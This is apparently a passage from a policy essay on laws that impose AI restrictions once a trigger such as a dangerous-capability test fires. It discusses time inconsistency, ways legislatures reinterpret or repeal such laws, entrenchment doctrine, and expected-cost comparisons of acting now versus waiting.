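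Delay also made some automatic cuts less believable as threats. The cuts to doctors' fees grew each time Congress overrode them, and the spending cuts due in 1991 had become far larger than any Congress had accepted before. Legislators could plausibly say that letting the cuts take effect would be reckless, although their own earlier choices had helped make it so. Even then, the threat of cuts led to budget agreements and offsetting savings.

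These well-known cases were chosen for what they illustrate, so they can't show how often automatic triggers fail. People tend to write about controversial triggers, but some work with little dispute. Social Security benefits, for example, have risen automatically with prices since 1975. However, this trigger gives people money instead of taking it away, so it may be a poor guide to how a costly restriction would fare.

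Most of the conditions were also much easier to establish than a dangerous capability or misalignment in an AI model. A deficit, for example, is calculated under published accounting rules. Even so, the official estimate of the 1990 deficit was wrong by more than $100 billion, and Silicon Valley Bank's capital figures gave little warning of its collapse.

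## What would keep an if-then law from being reinterpreted or repealed?

Even an accurate trigger achieves nothing if the government abandons the law once the trigger is met. This can happen without bad faith, because a commitment that made sense when the legislature made it may no longer suit the people who have to keep it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build anyway.

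Something similar could happen with an AI model. In the earlier example of doubters and worried people, a restriction cost 100 and the harm it prevented cost 400. Suppose a developer could make its model safe by spending 10 on safeguards. If the developer doesn't do this and the trigger fires, officials must halt the model, which costs 100, or leave it available. If they see a 20 percent chance of harm, leaving it available has an expected cost of 80, so they let the developer continue. A developer that expects this has no reason to spend the 10. If it were sure that officials would halt the model, it would build the safeguards, and society would lose 10 instead of an expected 80.

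The officials in this example make the best choice available at the time, but the developer expected that choice and has already acted differently because of it. The officials are not "stupid or evil", as Kydland and Prescott put it, or even short-sighted. The economist Stanley Fischer explains that until 1977, discretion seemed at least as good as a rule, because officials could always choose to do what a good rule would have required. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* describes how the idea has since influenced monetary policy, bank regulation and tax policy.

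Officials could be unusually tempted to let an AI developer continue after a trigger fires. By then, the model may be worth billions of dollars, its owners will have lobbyists, and a rival may be only months behind. The people a halt would protect don't know who they are, so they are unlikely to lobby for it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give two reasons why promises about powerful AI are hard to believe. One is a power shift, in which the gains from breaking a promise can outgrow the penalty. The other is a type shift, in which new people take office or the same people change their aims. They discuss American promises to rival countries, but both problems also apply to domestic law. A legislature that passes a law when AI earns little may have much more to gain from repealing it once AI provides much of the country's tax revenue.

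### Could the evidence make the law more popular?

Evidence that triggers the law might also persuade people that the law is necessary. Few legislators would want to remove a safeguard just after learning that a model could help kill thousands of people. The attack on Hugging Face has already had some of this effect, since the sponsors of the "kill switch" bill cited it.

An if-then law might survive simply because the public supports it, in which case it needs little special protection. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish laws that last because people still want them, such as the ban on murder, from laws that last because something prevents a majority from changing them.

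A good trigger fires before anyone has been hurt, when the only evidence may be a score on a test that few voters have heard of. People who lose access to the restricted model, however, will notice immediately. An attack would probably create more support for a restriction than a test score would, but a restriction passed then would come too late to prevent that attack. Supporters of an early trigger therefore can't count on public alarm to protect the law.

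### The ways out

A government can escape a law without repealing it. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2002) imagine a ban on bicycles in a park that a later legislature cannot repeal. That later legislature could redefine bicycles as two-wheeled vehicles made before 1900, order the park police to concentrate on litter, or give fined cyclists a tax cut. It could also close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area".

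An AI law would offer similar opportunities:

| Way out | Example | Defence | Weakness of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine a term | An agency decides that a slightly altered model is a new one that nobody has tested | Cover altered copies in the law itself | Drafters can't foresee every variation |
| Replace the measurer | A minister dismisses the head of the testing body | Let any of several bodies make the finding | One government may influence them all |
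| Decline to certify | An official calls a clear result inconclusive | Let the finding stand unless the official rejects it by a deadline | The official can always find a reason |
| Grant a waiver | A minister exempts a model that the army uses | Limit the grounds and duration, and publish each waiver | Military waivers may have to stay secret |
| Postpone | The legislature moves the start date back a year | Start with modest measures that companies can meet | The legislature can postpone again |
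| Withhold funds | The testing body keeps its powers but loses its staff | Pay for it with a levy on developers | The legislature can cut or divert the levy |
| Repeal | The legislature ends the law | Build public support, and add state laws or a treaty | An ordinary law can't prevent its own repeal |

Posner and Vermeule are not troubled by the tricks with the park, because courts often decide whether somebody has followed the form of a law while defeating its purpose. A judge could see through an altered model in the same way. Judges have a harder time dealing with an agency that runs fewer tests because it has less money, since American courts usually leave enforcement priorities to agencies. An underfunded testing body may therefore threaten the law more than an open repeal would.

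### How much protection the defences give

The most useful defence is probably to make the response take effect unless somebody acts to stop it, as with the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Cancelling an AI restriction in the US would then require both chambers of Congress to pass a bill, which the President could veto. Senators who opposed the bill could also prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators voted to end it. These obstacles would help keep the restriction in place, but they would make it harder to adopt if Congress had to approve it after the trigger fired.

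This defence fails if one party controls the government and wants the restriction gone. The budget process is also the main exception to the Senate's 60-vote rule, so a simple majority might be able to use it to remove a levy that funds the testing body.

When any one of several bodies can make the finding, a refusal by one doesn't block it. If each of three bodies had an independent 30 percent chance of wrongly declining to act, all three would decline only about 3 percent of the time. That chance would be higher if the same minister appointed all three heads, or if the same fear of foreign competition influenced them. Allowing any one body to act also produces more false alarms, which give opponents a better argument for repeal.

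Publishing test results makes them harder to ignore. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules for a similar reason, because everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them. A law could require publishing the score and the pass mark while keeping the dangerous details secret. But voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise if they think the breach benefits them. Patell and Guest raise this doubt about promises to foreign adversaries, and it seems just as relevant to promises to restrict a popular AI product.

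A right to sue would let outsiders challenge an agency that missed its deadline. In the United States they would generally have to show a concrete injury, and a fear of future catastrophe might not be enough. A company that had paid for safeguards while the agency excused its competitor might have a better case. Even a successful lawsuit could take so long that the response would come too late.

A law that escalates in small steps is less tempting to reinterpret or repeal, since a legislature is more likely to accept a two-week delay than a two-year halt. Once a small step has worked, the law's supporters can point to it. But if the danger requires a long halt, the law will eventually have to impose one, and each extra step gives opponents another chance to block it.

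Spending on compliance before the trigger fires could help more, depending on what the money buys. Patell and Guest explain that a cost already paid doesn't by itself change which choice is best later. A developer that has spent $1 billion on safety reports still gains from escaping a halt. If it has spent the money on safeguards that let it keep operating, it has much less to gain, and it may even want the government to enforce the law against rivals that spent nothing.

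#### State laws and treaties

State laws can remain in force after a federal agency has given up, and a company would have to win over several legislatures instead of one. But Congress can override state laws, as both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would do in part. State laws therefore provide this protection only if the federal law expressly preserves them.

Treaties offer more protection under international law than under domestic law. A majority in Congress can pass an ordinary law that violates a treaty, although the country's international obligations remain. Posner and Vermeule describe a treaty between the United States and an American Indian tribe that required the consent of three-quarters of the tribe's adult men for any change. Congress passed a law that violated the treaty, and in 1903 the Supreme Court refused to strike that law down.

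EU membership binds governments more tightly, because member states must keep their laws in line with EU law. A national parliament can't repeal the AI Act alone. The EU can still change the Act for every member state, as it did in 2026 when it postponed the high-risk duties.

A treaty could also make a country put something valuable at risk. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They consider such arrangements speculative and politically unlikely. A deposit that seems huge today might also be too small to matter to a country that had gained a great deal from powerful AI.

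### Can a legislature bind its successor?

An AI law could require a two-thirds majority to repeal it. A simple majority might repeal that requirement first, so repealing the requirement would also have to take a two-thirds majority. Posner and Vermeule show that such a law is logically possible, but American courts would be very unlikely to enforce it, because the accepted principle is that one legislature cannot bind the next.

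The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1879 in a dispute over Canfield, Ohio. The state legislature had "permanently established" the town as its county's seat and later decided to move the seat. The Court allowed the move because each legislature has the same power as the one before it.

Posner and Vermeule think courts should drop the principle that one Congress cannot bind a later one. They find no basis for it in the text of the Constitution, and they point out that Congress may already pass laws that expire on a set date. Like a ban on repeal, an expiry date limits a later Congress, which must vote to keep the law. They also think binding promises can be useful. For instance, a government that could not easily default on its debts might pay less interest.

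John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), object that a law binding later legislatures would work like part of the Constitution, which only the formal amendment process can change. Posner and Vermeule answer that the amendment rules govern changes to the Constitution itself and don't mention ordinary laws that are hard to repeal.

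Other critics worry more about the consequences. Roberts and Chemerinsky replied directly to Posner and Vermeule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). Levinson and Sachs summarise the critics as arguing that later legislatures know more than earlier ones, and that a temporary majority with extreme views could do lasting damage. Posner and Vermeule respond that such a majority could already do terrible things, like abolishing the army.

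That response doesn't deal with the problem of knowledge, which is especially serious for AI because a benchmark can become outdated within months. Binding future legislatures to the details of an AI trigger for decades would be unwise even if the law allowed it.

Congress can use weaker protections, such as requiring any later override to be explicit. Under the National Emergencies Act, a later law overrides the Act only if it names the Act and declares that it is overriding it. A similar clause in an AI law would make it harder for a vague sentence in a spending bill to weaken the trigger unnoticed. But a majority could still weaken the trigger explicitly, and Justice Antonin Scalia thought such clauses did not bind later Congresses at all.

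Congress could also require hearings before a repeal, or restrict when members may introduce a repeal bill. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) notes that opponents of entrenchment disagree about which of these obstacles are acceptable. Either chamber can usually remove these obstacles from its own procedures, as the House did with the special rules for the Medicare cost board.

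A contract can make repeal more expensive. If the government hired evaluators for ten years, it could owe them damages for ending the programme early. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts with several financial institutions when it changed the rules for them. However, damages would compensate the evaluators but would not restore the testing, and courts have sometimes refused to let a government give up its basic powers by contract.

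### Laws that create their own defenders

Political support can protect a law better than a legal barrier can. Congress could repeal Social Security, the American public pension programme, with an ordinary law. But the programme gave older people a shared interest in defending it and helped turn them into a powerful political group, as President Franklin Roosevelt had intended. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment. They suggest that a system of tradable pollution permits could likewise create businesses that want climate regulation to continue.

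An if-then law is vulnerable because, until its trigger is met, it gives nobody a benefit to defend, such as a pension or a tradable permit. Meanwhile, the companies it might restrict can grow richer and gain customers who depend on them. The law's opponents may therefore be much stronger when it takes effect than when it passed.

A legislature could reduce this disadvantage by giving some groups benefits from the start. For example, hospitals and software companies might get early access to new models, which they would lose if the law were repealed. Evaluators would also have a reason to defend the law, because their business depends on the testing. But they might be content with a law that required tests forever and never stopped a model.

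Another option is to give the decision to a body that politicians can't easily control, as many countries have done with interest rates. Levinson and Sachs describe how central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, agreed on minimum capital requirements for banks in the Basel Accords. Congress would have had to overrule both the Federal Reserve and an international agreement to change those requirements. Public testing bodies in several countries could agree on a common AI test in the same way.

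Levinson and Sachs point out that these political methods can block a later majority as effectively as a ban on repeal, although courts rarely object to them. People who oppose laws that bind future voters should therefore be uneasy about these methods too.

### When an escape is the right decision

Some triggers will fire because a test was faulty, and better defences might remove a danger that was real when the law passed. Keeping a restriction in these cases would impose a burden without any benefit and make people less willing to accept the next restriction.

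It is hard to allow good corrections without also allowing convenient ones. In the earlier example, the officials who saw a 20 percent chance of harm were right, given the figures they had, to let the model continue. But a law that permits every exception that looks sensible at the time will recreate the problem of the houses on the flood plain.

The law could deal with this by letting a developer challenge faulty evidence but not avoid a halt because of its cost. Letting a developer prove that a test was faulty does little to weaken its incentive to prepare, because neglecting safeguards cannot make a sound test faulty. But a developer can make a halt more expensive by neglecting safeguards and signing up customers who depend on the model. If expense were an excuse, the least prepared company would have the best claim to an exemption. If a sudden shutdown would harm a hospital, the agency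 could let existing users continue briefly under supervision while still barring new ones.

Escape clauses, review dates and expiry dates all allow corrections, but they have different effects when nobody acts:

| Provision | If nobody acts | Best use | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause, which lets an authority suspend the response on stated grounds | The response continues | Correcting an urgent mistake | Officials stretch the grounds |
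| Review date, by which an official or body must reassess the law | The law continues | Replacing outdated tests | Legislators ignore the review |
| Expiry date, after which the law lapses unless the legislature renews it | The law ends | Reassuring doubters that the law isn't permanent | Opponents only have to block renewal |

Expiry dates are particularly risky for an if-then law because it could lapse before the danger appears. If a law must be renewed every two years and each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, the law has about a 51 percent chance of surviving three renewals. James Madison warned in 1790 that if laws expired regularly, "the most violent struggles" would break out between those who wanted to revive them and those who wanted change. For AI, it seems better to put a review date on the trigger and an expiry date on each restriction. An agency would then have to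 justify a long halt with current evidence, but the law would still apply to later models.

Kydland and Prescott suggested another safeguard, that new rules for taxes, spending and the money supply take effect only after two years. If a similar delay applied to any loosening of an AI trigger, a developer facing a halt would gain little from lobbying for a change. The legislature could still repeal the delay. Corrections of proven errors would also need a faster route, because two years is a long time to keep a faulty test. They also made an exception for emergencies, which an AI law would have to define narrowly because a company facing a halt would surely call its own situation an emergency.

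### What a fragile law does to the bargain

The earlier calculation set q, the chance that an if-then law works when the danger arrives, at 0.8. For the law to work, the test must detect the danger, the response must start in time, and the law must survive pressure to reinterpret or repeal it. Suppose the chances of these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. If the three events are independent, q is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.57.

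The table shows the expected cost of the if-then law for the doubter, who puts the danger at 5 percent, and the worried person, who puts it at 60 percent.

| Chance that the law holds | q | Doubter | Worried person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 13 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 11 | 111 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 10 | 96 |
| *Do nothing* | | *20* | *240* |
| *Act now* | | *100* | *100* |

If the if-then law has a 70 percent chance of holding, both people are still better off with it than with doing nothing. But the worried person now prefers to act at once, and would choose the if-then law only if its chance of holding were above about 97 percent.

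Raising that chance from 0.7 to 0.9 saves the worried person 29 and the doubter only 2. Worried people should therefore be willing to concede a lot for a more durable law, perhaps a higher threshold or tighter limits on officials' other powers. Doubters may want something in return, because a law that is hard to repeal or reinterpret also prolongs the harm from a false alarm. A reliable way to challenge faulty tests would probably matter more to them than an expiry date.

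The case for an immediate restriction also depends on the restriction lasting. If it too had only a 0.7 chance of surviving until the danger arrived, its expected cost to the worried person would be at least 142, even if repeal recovered everything spent on it. That is slightly more than the 140 for the if-then law. Acting immediately would give companies time to adapt before the danger arrived, but it would also give opponents more time to get rid of the restriction.
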